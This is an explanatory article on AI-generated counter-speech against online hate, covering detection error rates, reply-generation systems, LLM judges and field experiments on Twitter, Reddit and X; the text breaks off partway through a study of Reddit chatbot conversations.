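# Automated Counter-Speech and the Ethics of AI That Argues with People Online

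## What counter-speech is and how machines produce it

Counter-speech is a reply that opposes hateful, false or extremist speech by argument, correction, appeal or disapproval, without removing the original post. Some people write it alone, while others join organised groups such as the Swedish #jagärhär ("I am here"), whose members answer hateful comments on Facebook together. Researchers have also built software to produce counter-speech. A counter-speech agent is software that finds hateful, false or extremist posts and writes and publishes replies, with or without a human approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and chooses its cause.

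Language models can write replies for almost no money, so one operator could now answer thousands of strangers a day. This raises an experimental question about whether the replies do any good and an ethical one about what the operator owes those strangers. Both answers depend a good deal on how the agent finds people, how often it picks the wrong ones, and who reads a reply before it goes out.

### Moderation, fact-checks and propaganda

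Platforms moderate mostly by removing posts or the accounts that spread them. They also attach warning labels, which *X under Musk's leadership* classes as "soft moderation". Both methods require control over the site. Counter-speech requires only an account, which is why Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, describe it as "speech against speech" rather than "power against speech". *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* instead treats counter-speech as a form of moderation that citizens carry out together, and someone who receives two hundred disapproving replies might see it that way too. If a platform ran its own agent to answer every post it flagged, the replies would be hard to classify as either speech or power alone.

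A fact-check label shows every reader the same words and is not addressed to anyone in particular. Fact-checkers also write verdicts, which are short texts on whether a claim is true. A verdict becomes counter-speech when someone posts it as a reply to the person who made the claim. Fact-checkers' professional code calls for precise, non-partisan, unemotional language. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026) compares this code with the rules for people who answer hate on behalf of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Those rules are to be kind, to attack the message and not its author, and to acknowledge the fear that may lie under the hostility.

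Counter-speech is hardest to distinguish from propaganda. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 390 replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, combining 13 rhetorical techniques with 10 writing styles. Five politics students then compared the replies in pairs. Their choices ranked repetition in an emotional style as the most persuasive combination, fear mongering in an empathic style as the most emotionally stirring, and card stacking (showing only the evidence that favours one side) in a metaphorical style as the most shareable. The team then built its reply generators around those combinations.

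All three techniques appear in standard lists of propaganda methods. Five raters and three claims are too few for a reliable ranking, but the episode shows that counter-speech can use propaganda methods even when its cause is good and its target is well chosen. If counter-speech differs from propaganda, it must differ in how honestly and openly it argues.

### Where the idea comes from

Accounts of counter-speech usually begin with *Whitney v. California* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a conviction under a California law. In a separate opinion, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that where there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence" (Milestone Documents, *Whitney v. California*). The National Constitution Center traces a line from that opinion to *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Court held that government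 may generally restrict speech only if it is directed to, and likely to cause, immediate lawless action.

People who quote the phrase tend to leave out its context. Brandeis was discussing what a government may punish, not whether a reply in a comment thread changes anyone's mind. In *Counterspeech*, a literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, Buerger (2024) points out that neither Brandeis nor the platform executives who later took up the remedy cited evidence for it. In 2016, one of those executives, Facebook's then chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, called counter-speech by far the best answer to hate.

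Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, did much to turn the slogan into a research subject. Her 2014 work treated replies to dangerous speech as a tool for preventing genocide. In 2016 she and her colleagues published a field study of Twitter that sorted replies into eight strategies. Many later lists of strategies, including those computer scientists use to label training data, are revisions of that one.

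### Audiences and strategies

A public reply has up to three audiences. The interlocutor wrote the post being answered, the targets are the people or group it attacks, and the onlookers are everyone else who reads the exchange. Buerger reports that most of the counter-speakers whom the Dangerous Speech Project has interviewed do not count on changing the interlocutor's mind. They write for the onlookers, especially the "movable middle", people without firm views. Others want the targets to see that somebody objects. These aims can conflict, since a joke that delights onlookers may humiliate the interlocutor.

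Suppose someone posts in a town's Facebook group: "Refugees get brand-new flats on Mill Lane while locals wait ten years. Parasites, the lot of them." The main strategies would produce replies like these (all invented, figures included):

- Facts: "The council publishes its lettings. Refugee families got 4 of last year's 212 flats, and they came off the same waiting list."
- Empathy: "Ten years is a rotten wait and I'd be furious too. The family at number 9 spent two winters in a tent before they got here."
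- Disapproval: "You can complain about housing in this group without calling your neighbours parasites."
- Warning of consequences: "Your full name and your employer are on your profile. Think about who reads this."
- Humour: "I've seen number 9. One working radiator and a view of the bins. Truly they live like kings."

The warning is close to a threat, and it would read differently coming from a neighbour than from an automated account that runs day and night.

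Benesch's list also included pointing out hypocrisy, claiming a shared identity with the other person, choice of tone, and use of images. Later researchers dropped some of these and added others, such as the counter-question. Wang and colleagues found twenty labels in the literature and reduced them to three choices: question or statement, positive or negative tone, and appeal to reason or to feeling.

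### Detection and its errors

An agent first uses a classifier to score each new comment, and treats everything above a cutoff as hateful or aggressive. Tempska's *AI Policy and Practice*, a presentation from the company Samurai Labs, shows how one detector processes the string "ccant believ he sad ur an id10+…!". The software first restores this to "i can not believe he said you are an idiot". It then parses the sentence, finds "you" joined to "are" without a negation, and recognises "an idiot" as abusive. It also checks whether the insult is inside reported speech that the writer rejects, as it is here, whereas a cruder system would send a rebuke without checking.

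A hate speech detector's recall is the share of real cases it catches, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. Moving the cutoff for flagging a post raises one and lowers the other. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested widely used open-source classifiers and Perspective, a commercial scoring service, on real tweets. In every language tested, full automation would either flag large amounts of harmless material or miss much of the hate. The main cause was swearing and aggression that attacked no protected group, which made up on average 38% of the half-percent of tweets with the highest hate scores. *HateDay* (2024), a dataset that represents a single day on Twitter, shows the same weakness, which gets worse as the ratio of offensive to hateful posts rises.

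Newer language models may well judge single comments better than these classifiers. They still face the arithmetic of rare events. In the Reddit community r/MensRights, Tempska counted 1,192 verbally aggressive comments among 132,086 in early 2019, the baseline period of a bot experiment. That is about 0.9%. Now assume a detector that catches 90% of aggressive comments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and give it a million comments from such a community:

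| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Not aggressive | 9,910 | 981,090 | 991,000 |
| Total | 18,010 | 981,990 | 1,000,000 |

Of 18,010 flags, 9,910 are wrong. If the agent answers them all, 55% of its replies go to people whose comments were harmless, even though the detector is right about 99% of harmless comments. In general, with a share *p* of aggressive comments, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most flags are wrong. At an aggression rate of 0.1%, about one in twelve of the same detector's flags would be correct.

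A detector needs a very low false-alarm rate to avoid this problem. Samurai Labs reports 93% precision for its own detector. To reach that precision at 90% recall in this example, a detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,600 harmless comments.

When a detector wrongly flags a post as hateful, an automated reply publicly scolds its author for hatred they never expressed, whereas a removal system would only take the post down. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, add that speakers of African American English are more exposed to such errors, because Google Jigsaw's widely used toxicity detector is more likely to mark their dialect as toxic. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent soften its tone when the detector's confidence is lower.

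### From flag to reply

The operator next has to decide whom to answer. One policy is to target repeat offenders; a later Samurai Labs experiment included only users who attacked someone at least once a week. Another is to reply where nobody else is objecting. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, traced the spread of six hateful posts on Bluesky. For the three that used coded language, at least 97% of the reposters shared the hostility, and no wave of objections followed. The three more explicit posts drew plenty of counter-speech from ordinary users. Six posts are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, an agent would add most by replying to coded hate, which cautious detectors also tend to miss.

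The next step is writing the reply, and the methods for doing this have changed a good deal. In the simplest, people write messages in advance and the agent sends them unchanged or lightly varied. The Samurai Labs bot had more than 100,000 variants of such messages. The operator can know beforehand everything the system might say, but the replies never engage with what the person wrote.

Generating a contextualised reply, written for one post, requires a model. In 2019 a team from UC Santa Barbara and Intel collected about 5,000 conversations from Reddit and 12,000 from Gab, paid crowd workers to write interventions, and trained text generators on the result. According to Axios' *Fighting hate with AI-powered retorts*, some of the output could pass for human and some was gibberish ("If you don't agree with you, there's no need to resort to name calling"). Raters preferred the human replies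 more than two-thirds of the time.

CONAN, a dataset from the same year, used experts from NGOs instead of crowd workers to write answers to Islamophobic messages in English, French and Italian. A model trained on such pairs learns to answer a hateful message with the kind of reply a practitioner would give. Later datasets extended the method to other targets of hate. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes a Llama 2 model trained on one of these later datasets and on 5,020 Reddit conversations. Its developers also gave it profiles of the users it was answering so that it could personalise its replies, fitting them to what the operator knew or inferred about each user.

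Trained generators of this sort often invent facts or retreat into generalities, so newer systems look things up first. In Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Counter with Evidence!*, the system is called FIRE and runs as follows:

1. A small encoder turns the post into a vector and compares it with thousands of posts that human annotators have sorted into five types: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy, dehumanisation, and non-factual hate such as plain disgust. The type whose closest examples are most similar on average wins.
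2. The system computes a purity score, the share of the post's nearest neighbours that belong to the winning type. If the score is low, the next model sees examples of the two likeliest types and must choose between them and justify the choice.
3. That model, the analyst, names the target group and the type of hate, writes out its reasoning and drafts a search query.
4. For misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, the query goes to a web search. For the other types it does not, on the theory that no statistic answers a slur.
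5. A second model writes the reply from the analysis, the examples and any evidence.

About half of the 4,784 posts in the team's dataset are of types that trigger a search. In a manual check of 100 retrievals, 92% of the evidence came from institutional or mainstream sources. This suggests that the sources were generally sound, but it doesn't show whether the replies used them correctly.

Large models can produce counter-speech without special training if they have a good prompt. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) gave models of seven to nine billion parameters a description of the stereotype beneath each message. The description covered what the stereotype attributes to the group and whether it presents this as true of all members, true of most, or part of their nature. The resulting replies were more specific and better argued than those from models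 given only the message. Martone and colleagues put guidelines and source documents into the prompt of GPT-4o mini, then had 23 fact-checkers and NGO staff revise the 324 drafts.

Their study shows most clearly what review adds. The experts left about 40% of drafts untouched. They spent an average of eight minutes per draft, much of it removing stock phrases such as "it's important to recognize". Some edits changed the substance. One draft conceded that Barack Obama had expressed concern about immigration. The reviewer added that this was in 2005, when Obama was a senator, and cut a closing sentence on immigrants' contributions because it broke the fact-checkers' rule of neutrality. Raters preferred the edited version in 63 to 68% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, but the test covered only the drafts the experts had changed most.

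Posting a reply also involves choosing the account's name, its picture and when to post. Samurai Labs delayed its bot's replies to make it seem more human. When people answer, the agent can stop replying, send another prepared message or continue the conversation. It can also measure the response by counting likes and deletions, and by tracking whether the person it replied to posts less hate in the following weeks. Learning whether anyone's attitude has changed requires asking them.

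### Degrees of automation

Operators differ in how much of this chain they automate. In the most cautious arrangement, the software drafts a reply, and a person edits it freely and posts it under their own name. Chung and colleagues recommend this use and compare it to email-writing aids. Rogers reports in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech* that NGO staff who tried such a tool against Islamophobia on Twitter liked it, but they often had to change the drafts and did not want it to replace manual writing. In a more automated arrangement, the agent finds the post and writes the reply, and a person approves or rejects it. If the agent posts without approval, people discover its mistakes afterwards, through complaints or spot checks.

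Human approval can become so brief that the system is in effect posting on its own. Reviewing the 18,010 flags in the example above would take about 2,400 hours at eight minutes each, but 50 hours at ten seconds each. In ten seconds, a reviewer might notice a misread joke but probably not a missing date on a quotation from Obama. A promise of "a human in the loop" therefore doesn't guarantee much unless the operator says how long the reviewer spends on each flag.

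### Scoring the replies

Developers need a way to compare generators. The easiest scores to compute, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a machine's reply shares with a human-written reference, while BERTScore compares their meanings. But a hateful post has many good answers, most of which look nothing like the reference. Human raters do better, either grading each reply on a scale for qualities like relevance or aggressiveness, or picking the better of two. This work is slow and means reading hate all day, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge.

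Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, compared twelve LLM judges with expert scores for 1,400 human-written replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best judge reached 0.19 when grading single replies and 0.25 when choosing between two. Operators may most want to know whether a reply is usable as it stands. On that question, no judge beat chance when grading single replies or choosing between two replies to the same post. A few did when choosing between replies to different posts, but the best reached only 0.04. Some judges gave every reply the lowest score.

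The difficulty of the task explains part of this. Martone and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.21 among their own human raters when comparing drafts with edited versions. The experts in the judging study gave half of the human-written replies the lowest mark for usability, which also casts doubt on the references that BLEU relies on. But noise can't explain everything, because the AI judges agreed with one another far more than with the experts. One pair reached 0.76 on whether replies made coherent, specific arguments, while neither got above 0.21 with the experts on the same comparisons. The AI judges seem to share a taste that the experts do not. All twelve were open-weight models behind today's frontier, so a stronger judge may do better. Until someone shows that, high marks from other models alone are weak evidence that a system is good. Kronfeld and colleagues and Damo and colleagues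 both used AI judges, but also asked people.

### Terms for reading the experiments

None of these scores measures what a reply does to anybody. That takes an experiment, ideally a field experiment, which tries the replies on real users of real platforms. Four terms recur in the results:

- Random assignment: chance decides who gets a reply, so any difference between the groups at the start is down to luck.
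- Control group: the people who get no reply, or a neutral one, and whose behaviour indicates what would have happened anyway.
- Standard deviation: a measure of how widely individual values spread around their average. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small beside the ordinary differences between people.
- P-value: the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this is below 0.05, which says nothing about whether the effect is big enough to matter.

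## Effects of human-written counter-speech on the person answered

Researchers tested counter-speech in the field years before language models could write a usable reply. People wrote the messages in these trials, and software at most assembled a variant and posted it. Researchers usually found users who had just posted something hateful, replied to a random selection of them, and tracked what both groups posted over the following weeks. Most of the trials took place on Twitter between 2015 and early 2021.

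### Who delivers the rebuke

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, asked whether the effect of a rebuke depends on who sends it. In August and September 2015 he searched Twitter for people who had directed the n-word at another user. He kept only regularly offensive accounts that belonged to white men or were anonymous, and read the exchanges himself to exclude minors and friends who were joking. That left 242 users. About four-fifths of them received the same reply within a day of the offending tweet, reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them". The rest formed the control group.

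The replies came from accounts that Munger controlled. Each showed a cartoon of a white or a black man, with a name to match, and had either ten followers at most or just over 500, which he had bought. He filled their histories with harmless tweets about things like strawberry season, and only three users accused the accounts of being bots. (Whether anyone may invent such people for a good cause is a separate question.)

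Only the white man with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. In the first week, the 50 users who heard from him used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after adjustment for previous use. The difference averaged 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months it was no longer significant. Over the month, this came to an estimated 186 fewer slurs, or between three and four per user, with about half the reduction in the first week.

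The other three accounts were associated with smaller falls in slur use, which chance could explain. With fewer than fifty people in each of those groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some users disappeared or went private, and Munger counted their later slurs as zero because they had stopped harassing anyone in public. When he assumed instead that they had carried on as before, the first-week figure fell only from 0.26 to 0.25.

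The reduction appeared only among the 158 anonymous users, who showed neither a real name nor a face. Among the other 84, no account reduced slurs, and those who heard from the black man with few followers used the slur 0.28 times a day more in the following week. Munger had predicted the opposite, expecting anonymous users to care less about a stranger's disapproval. The result fits the theory that people who hide their personal identity rely more on group norms. But users choose whether to be anonymous, so some other trait may explain the difference.

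Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, also found that identity and status worked only together. They studied 957 Arab Twitter users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. A fictitious account named Mohammed Ahmed sent users one of five rebukes: a plain one, an appeal to shared Arab or religious identity, or either appeal with an endorsement from elite figures. Only the endorsed religious appeal consistently reduced anti-Shia tweets. Compared with the control group, its recipients posted 0.9 fewer on the first day, 1.6 fewer over the rest of the week, 2.8 fewer in the second week and 6.4 fewer in the rest of the month.

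This effect appears to last much longer than Munger's. However, the median user had posted just one such tweet in the matching half-month before treatment, and the mean was about five, so a fall of 6.4 must come mostly from a few very prolific accounts. By the end of the month, 162 accounts had dropped out of the data, though counting their tweets as zero still leaves a fall of 5.2. In Yemen, Syria and Iraq, where sectarian war was part of daily life, the researchers found no significant change in the first two weeks, but they had fewer than 200 users there.

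To copy either result, an operator would have to know the race or religion of the person being answered and supply a high-status messenger to suit. Race and religion are hard to know about a stranger, particularly an anonymous one.

### What the message says

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) tested whether a reply's wording can work without relying on the sender's identity. They kept the sender neutral and varied the message. People ran six accounts with about 100 followers each and no visible gender, ethnicity or nationality. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they replied to English-speaking users whose tweets the team had checked by hand for racism or xenophobia. The analysis covers 1,350 users, with 538 in the control group and between 259 and 284 in the group for each of three strategies.

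The empathy reply pointed to the people the tweet could hurt, as in "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". The warning reminded users that friends and family could see the tweet too. For humour, the accounts posted a picture of an animal getting in the way, with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting". The team then compared six outcomes with those of the control group. Humour and warnings had no significant effect on any of them. Empathy did better:

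| Outcome over four weeks | Empathy group against control | P-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the original tweet | 8.4 percentage points more (0.21 standard deviations) | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| Number of xenophobic tweets | 1.3 fewer (0.10) | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| Number of all tweets | 91.6 fewer (0.13) | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| Xenophobic share of tweets | No significant difference | | |
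| Share of earlier tweets deleted | No significant difference | | |
| Negativity of tone | No significant difference | | |

The p-values in the last column are adjusted for the number of tests. If a message had no effect and the six outcomes were independent, at least one unadjusted p-value would still fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. None of the adjusted values is below 0.05. A joint test across outcomes gives a p-value of 0.017 for the empathy message, so it probably had some effect, but the trial does not show with much confidence what that effect was. Two members of the team have since tested a related approach in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (2025), which also examines how far other users amplify the hate.

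Warnings had more success in Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), *Short of Suspension*. After Twitter suspended 27 hateful accounts, the researchers selected 4,327 of the accounts' followers who also regularly used hateful language. They randomly assigned each follower to a control group or to receive one of six public warnings, which said that someone they followed had been suspended and that the same could happen to them. In the following week, the warnings reduced the hateful share of users' tweets by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a reduction of about a tenth. The researchers found no lasting effect.

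The two results on warnings may not conflict. Losing an account is a more definite threat than embarrassment in front of relatives, and the users warned about suspension had a recent example of it. The trial by Yildirim and colleagues was also three times as large, so it could detect a small effect that Hangartner and colleagues would have missed. Yildirim and colleagues were puzzled that messages stressing the consequences of suspension did no better than the rest, and if anything did worse. They suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language, with fear playing little part.

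Researchers have generally struggled to show that one wording works better than another. In *Don't @ Me*, Munger (2020) rebuked people in uncivil political arguments in the month before the 2016 US election. Moral appeals reduced incivility more than messages without moral content over the first week, although not on the first day. Munger had expected different kinds of moral appeal to work differently on Republicans and Democrats, but they did not. Even the case for empathy over humour and warnings rests mainly on finding a detectable effect for empathy and not for the other two, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between them.

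### A bot with prepared messages

In most of these trials someone checked each case by hand, which would be impractical for an agent answering thousands of people a day. Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, automated the whole process. For about six months the Samurai Labs bot monitored two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, and answered personal attacks with prepared messages built from interchangeable parts. It posted under a male username, from an account bought for its history. To make the account look human, one of the experimenters also posted from it every day about octopuses and jazz albums.

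The bot sent three kinds of message. The first expressed disapproval through a show of sympathy ("i hear you, bro") followed by a request for kinder words. The second praised respect and open-mindedness in general terms, and the third asked users to remember the human being on the other side of the screen. The study compared the share of a user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and the 60 days after the intervention.

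| Group | Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General norms | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No message | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three declines were significant relative to the control group, and the three kinds of message did not differ significantly from one another. The declines were respectable, at a fifth to a third of all attacks over two months.

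The results are hard to take at face value because the researchers did not randomly assign users to hear from the bot. The treated users came from the two chosen communities and the control users from others. A treated user's 60 days also began just after an attack, while each control user's began at a random moment. People tend to be angrier than usual just before someone tells them off, so treated users would probably have calmed down a little anyway. The researchers report that r/MensRights also improved relative to similar communities without the bot, which is some evidence that the bot had an effect, though something else could have changed there during those months.

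Bilewicz and colleagues also included only users who commented at least as often afterwards as before, so the results leave out anyone the bot annoyed into leaving Reddit or shamed into posting less. Four of the seven researchers worked for Samurai Labs, and the company's detector both triggered the replies and scored the outcome. A fully randomised trial, which the researchers call for, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

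### Polite and hostile replies

The counter-speakers in these trials were all fairly polite, but real counter-speakers often aren't. A trial that insulted thousands of randomly chosen strangers would be unlikely to get ethical approval, so the evidence on hostile counter-speech comes from observational studies.

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*, studied newcomers to 25 hateful Reddit communities. They matched newcomers whose first comment drew a reply with newcomers whose first comment drew none, based on account age and the comment's length, tone and thread position. Newcomers who received hostile counter-speech were 0.88 times as likely to keep taking part as those who received no reply. Those who received polite counter-speech were about as likely to continue as those who received no reply. A news article from the researchers'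 university, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024), quotes one of them saying that polite counter-speech "isn't doing enough".

The team has since revised the study and reversed much of that conclusion. The new version covers 104 communities and 16,513 matched sets of three newcomers. Those who received counter-speech were about two percentage points less likely to return. This was also true for non-toxic replies alone. The difference was not significant for toxic replies, and newcomers were more likely to answer them with incivility.

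In the earlier version, fewer than a third of the replies that the main classifier labelled as counter-speech were counter-speech. The pattern also appeared with a stricter classifier, but that one was right only half the time.

Even with perfect labels, there would be a deeper problem, because people don't hand out insults at random. Suppose some newcomers are sincere recruits, half of whom come back, and the rest are passing provocateurs, a fifth of whom come back. Suppose also that provocateurs make up 40% of those who receive hostile replies and 20% of everyone else. Then 38% of those who receive hostile replies return, against 44% of the others. The ratio is 0.86, a slightly larger apparent effect than the published 0.88, even though the replies in this example have no effect. Matching people on account age and comment length removes the problem only if those features identify the provocateurs.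 The same objection applies to the revised finding, and an even smaller imbalance between the groups could explain its gap of two percentage points.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* followed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Hate and toxicity were lowest after people simply stated an opinion without insults, whether or not they offered facts. Sarcasm was also associated with better discussion in some cases, especially where organised extremists were active. Plain speaking may calm people down, or people may speak plainly in discussions that are already going well. Together, these studies give an operator no good reason to make an agent rude.

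### What counts as working

These studies use the word "effective" for quite different things. Imagine a user who gets a reply and from then on posts half as much as before on every subject, with hatred making up the same share of the total. The studies would score this person as follows:

| Study | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Munger on racist slurs | Slurs per day | Improved |
| Siegel and Badaan | Number of anti-Shia tweets | Improved |
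| Hangartner and colleagues | Number of xenophobic tweets | Improved |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Xenophobic share of tweets | Unchanged |
| Yildirim and colleagues | Hateful share of tweets | Unchanged |
| Bilewicz and colleagues | Share of comments that are attacks | Left out of the sample |
| Hickey and colleagues | Whether a newcomer keeps taking part | Unchanged |

Something like this may have happened in the empathy trial. Its recipients posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets and 91.6 fewer tweets in all, so the drop in other tweets was about seventy times the drop in xenophobic ones. Both estimates are imprecise, and the trial could have missed a real fall in the xenophobic share. Still, the simplest reading is that some people tweeted less for a while. Hangartner and colleagues ask future researchers to watch for "chilling" effects beyond hate speech, which an operator who tracked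 only xenophobic tweets would miss.

Deletion is just as ambiguous, since a user might delete a tweet out of remorse, because it had started to attract attention, or to avoid a suspension. Deletion does at least mean that the people the tweet attacks no longer see it, but it is weak evidence of what the user will write later. In the same trial, the evidence for more deletion was stronger than the evidence for less hate afterwards.

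Researchers did not ask the interlocutors about their beliefs in any of the trials. Someone can stop using a slur without changing his views, or begin to doubt his views but keep posting as before because his friends expect it. A change in behaviour is therefore not evidence of a change in belief unless other explanations are ruled out, and most of the evidence here favours those explanations. In Munger's first trial, every account sent the same message but only one clearly got results, which suggests that social pressure had more effect than any reason in the message. The suspension warnings gave users no reason to think better of anyone. The effects of both faded, as one would expect if people had become careful for a time. Empathy messages are the most likely exception because they encourage users to see the target differently, but that trial did not measure whether anyone did.

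The value of a drop in slurs depends on what the operator wants. People who would have received the slurs benefit from a month with fewer of them, whatever the sender privately thinks. For an organisation trying to draw people out of extremism, a sender's silence could even be a bad sign if that person has moved to a more extreme forum. In the first version of their paper, Hickey and colleagues found that newcomers who met counter-speech stayed as active across Reddit as those who got no reply, but they could not see whether any had also joined a more extreme forum outside Reddit.

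To measure beliefs, researchers would have to survey people who have just been caught using slurs, and many of them would refuse or give socially acceptable answers. A seemingly unrelated survey some weeks later would avoid part of that problem, but only among users willing to fill it in.

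## Effects of AI-written replies and conversations on the person answered

In most of the trials above, many people received nearly the same message. A language model can instead respond to what each person wrote and keep replying for as long as that person wants to argue. Researchers have tested both abilities on users who had just posted something abusive, with disappointing results. Other researchers have found that language models can change the minds of paid study participants better than skilled human persuaders can. An operator's expectations should depend on why these results differ.

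### Tailored replies to hateful posts

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran what they believed to be the first field experiment on counter-speech written by a language model. In June and July 2024, they searched X for posts containing slurs and the names of often-attacked groups, checked by hand that each post was hateful, and randomly assigned the people who had posted them to five groups. One group got no reply. Two got prepared messages, one encouraging empathy and the other warning of consequences. The last two got replies with the same two aims, but tailored to each post and written by Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

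The team prompted the model to work out why the post was harmful and answer in 30 to 40 words, then checked the tone of every reply before posting it. Their accounts passed for ordinary users, with unisex names and histories that included remarks about sunsets. The team followed the 2,664 people in the analysis for two weeks.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
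|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Prepared, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Prepared, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Contextualised, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Contextualised, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the prepared warning significantly reduced hate. Its recipients wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group, which received no reply (p = 0.022), a fall of about 11%. The contextualised replies did not significantly improve any measure. After adjustment for users' earlier behaviour, people who received contextualised empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than the control group (p = 0.035). If the groups were equal in size, the raw figures come to about 20 deletions in the contextualised empathy group and 38 in the control group. The prepared empathy message had almost the same result (2.6 points, p = 0.055), so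 the effect may be due more to the appeal to empathy than to the AI.

The "backfire" in the title is based mainly on comparing contextualised replies with prepared ones. Users who got the contextualised warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than users who got the prepared warning (p = 0.032). After adjustment, contextualised empathy left users 2.8 percentage points more toxic than prepared empathy did (p = 0.048), compared with a raw gap of 6.8 points. Neither contextualised reply significantly increased hateful posts or toxicity compared with no reply.

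Bär and colleagues compared each of four replies with no reply, and each of the two contextualised replies with its prepared counterpart, on three outcomes. They did not adjust the p-values for the resulting 18 tests. Four were below 0.05, when chance alone would usually produce about one. But the tests share groups, so an unusually mild set of people in the prepared-warning group could account for two of the four. A strict correction, dividing 0.05 by 18, would require a p-value below 0.003, and none of the results is close to that. The difference between the two warnings was also no longer significant (p = 0.107) when the team allowed effects to differ for paying X subscribers. The trial is therefore better evidence that contextualised replies had no large benefit than that they did harm.

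The trial also can't separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of tailoring, because people wrote all the prepared messages and a model wrote all the contextualised ones. Separating them would have required tailored replies written by people, or general ones written by the model. Bär and colleagues suspect that users recognised the machine's writing and resented it, but they did not ask them. Tailoring itself might also do harm, because a reply that addresses the details of a post gives the person who wrote the post something to dispute.

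Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* tested 36 configurations of Llama 2 and showed crowd workers replies from seven of them. Giving the model the preceding comments and some of the user's posting history made its replies seem more persuasive, while several other kinds of tailoring made them seem worse. However, the crowd workers were guessing how someone who had posted a toxic comment would react, and the replies were never tested on the people who posted those comments.

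Bär and colleagues' results for empathy and warnings also reversed those of Hangartner and colleagues' 2021 Twitter trial, in which empathy seemed to increase deletions and warnings had no detectable effect. Bär and colleagues modelled their prepared messages on that trial, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain the reversal. They suggest that the platform had become more hostile in the meantime and that users faced fewer repercussions. Those changes could explain why empathy failed, but they should have weakened the warnings too.

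The researchers also doubt that their trial was too small to detect modest benefits, since it was larger than the earlier trials they cite. But it had five groups, so each comparison involved only about 1,070 people. Perhaps one short reply from a stranger has a small effect at best, and chance affected which strategy came out ahead in each trial.

### Conversations with moderated Reddit users

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people to a private conversation and told them they would be talking to a chatbot. Seven large Reddit communities, including r/aww and r/india, took part. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the team contacted users whose comments these communities had removed and the Perspective scoring service had rated toxic. Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed to take part without payment. The team then randomly assigned them either to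 talk to a bot or to receive no further contact. It recorded 553 conversations, with a median of three messages from each side.

In the first wave, the bots opened by asking people why they had written the removed comment. One bot told stories to show why the comment was inappropriate, another cited the community's norms, and a third had no set style. Many participants got defensive or found the bots condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

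For the second wave, the team told the bots to be more casual and to dwell less on the comment. These bots began by asking what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had done anything online they weren't proud of. The share of conversations in which participants reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%. One user said the talk had been cathartic and promised to try to be less toxic.

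The improvement can't be attributed to the gentler prompts alone, because the team did not randomly assign people to waves. The second invitation was also vaguer, offering a chat about how people used Reddit without mentioning the removed comment, so people who wanted to dispute the removal had less reason to accept. Only 9% of those invited accepted, compared with 20% for the first invitation. The model also changed, from GPT-3.5 for early participants to GPT-4 for later ones.

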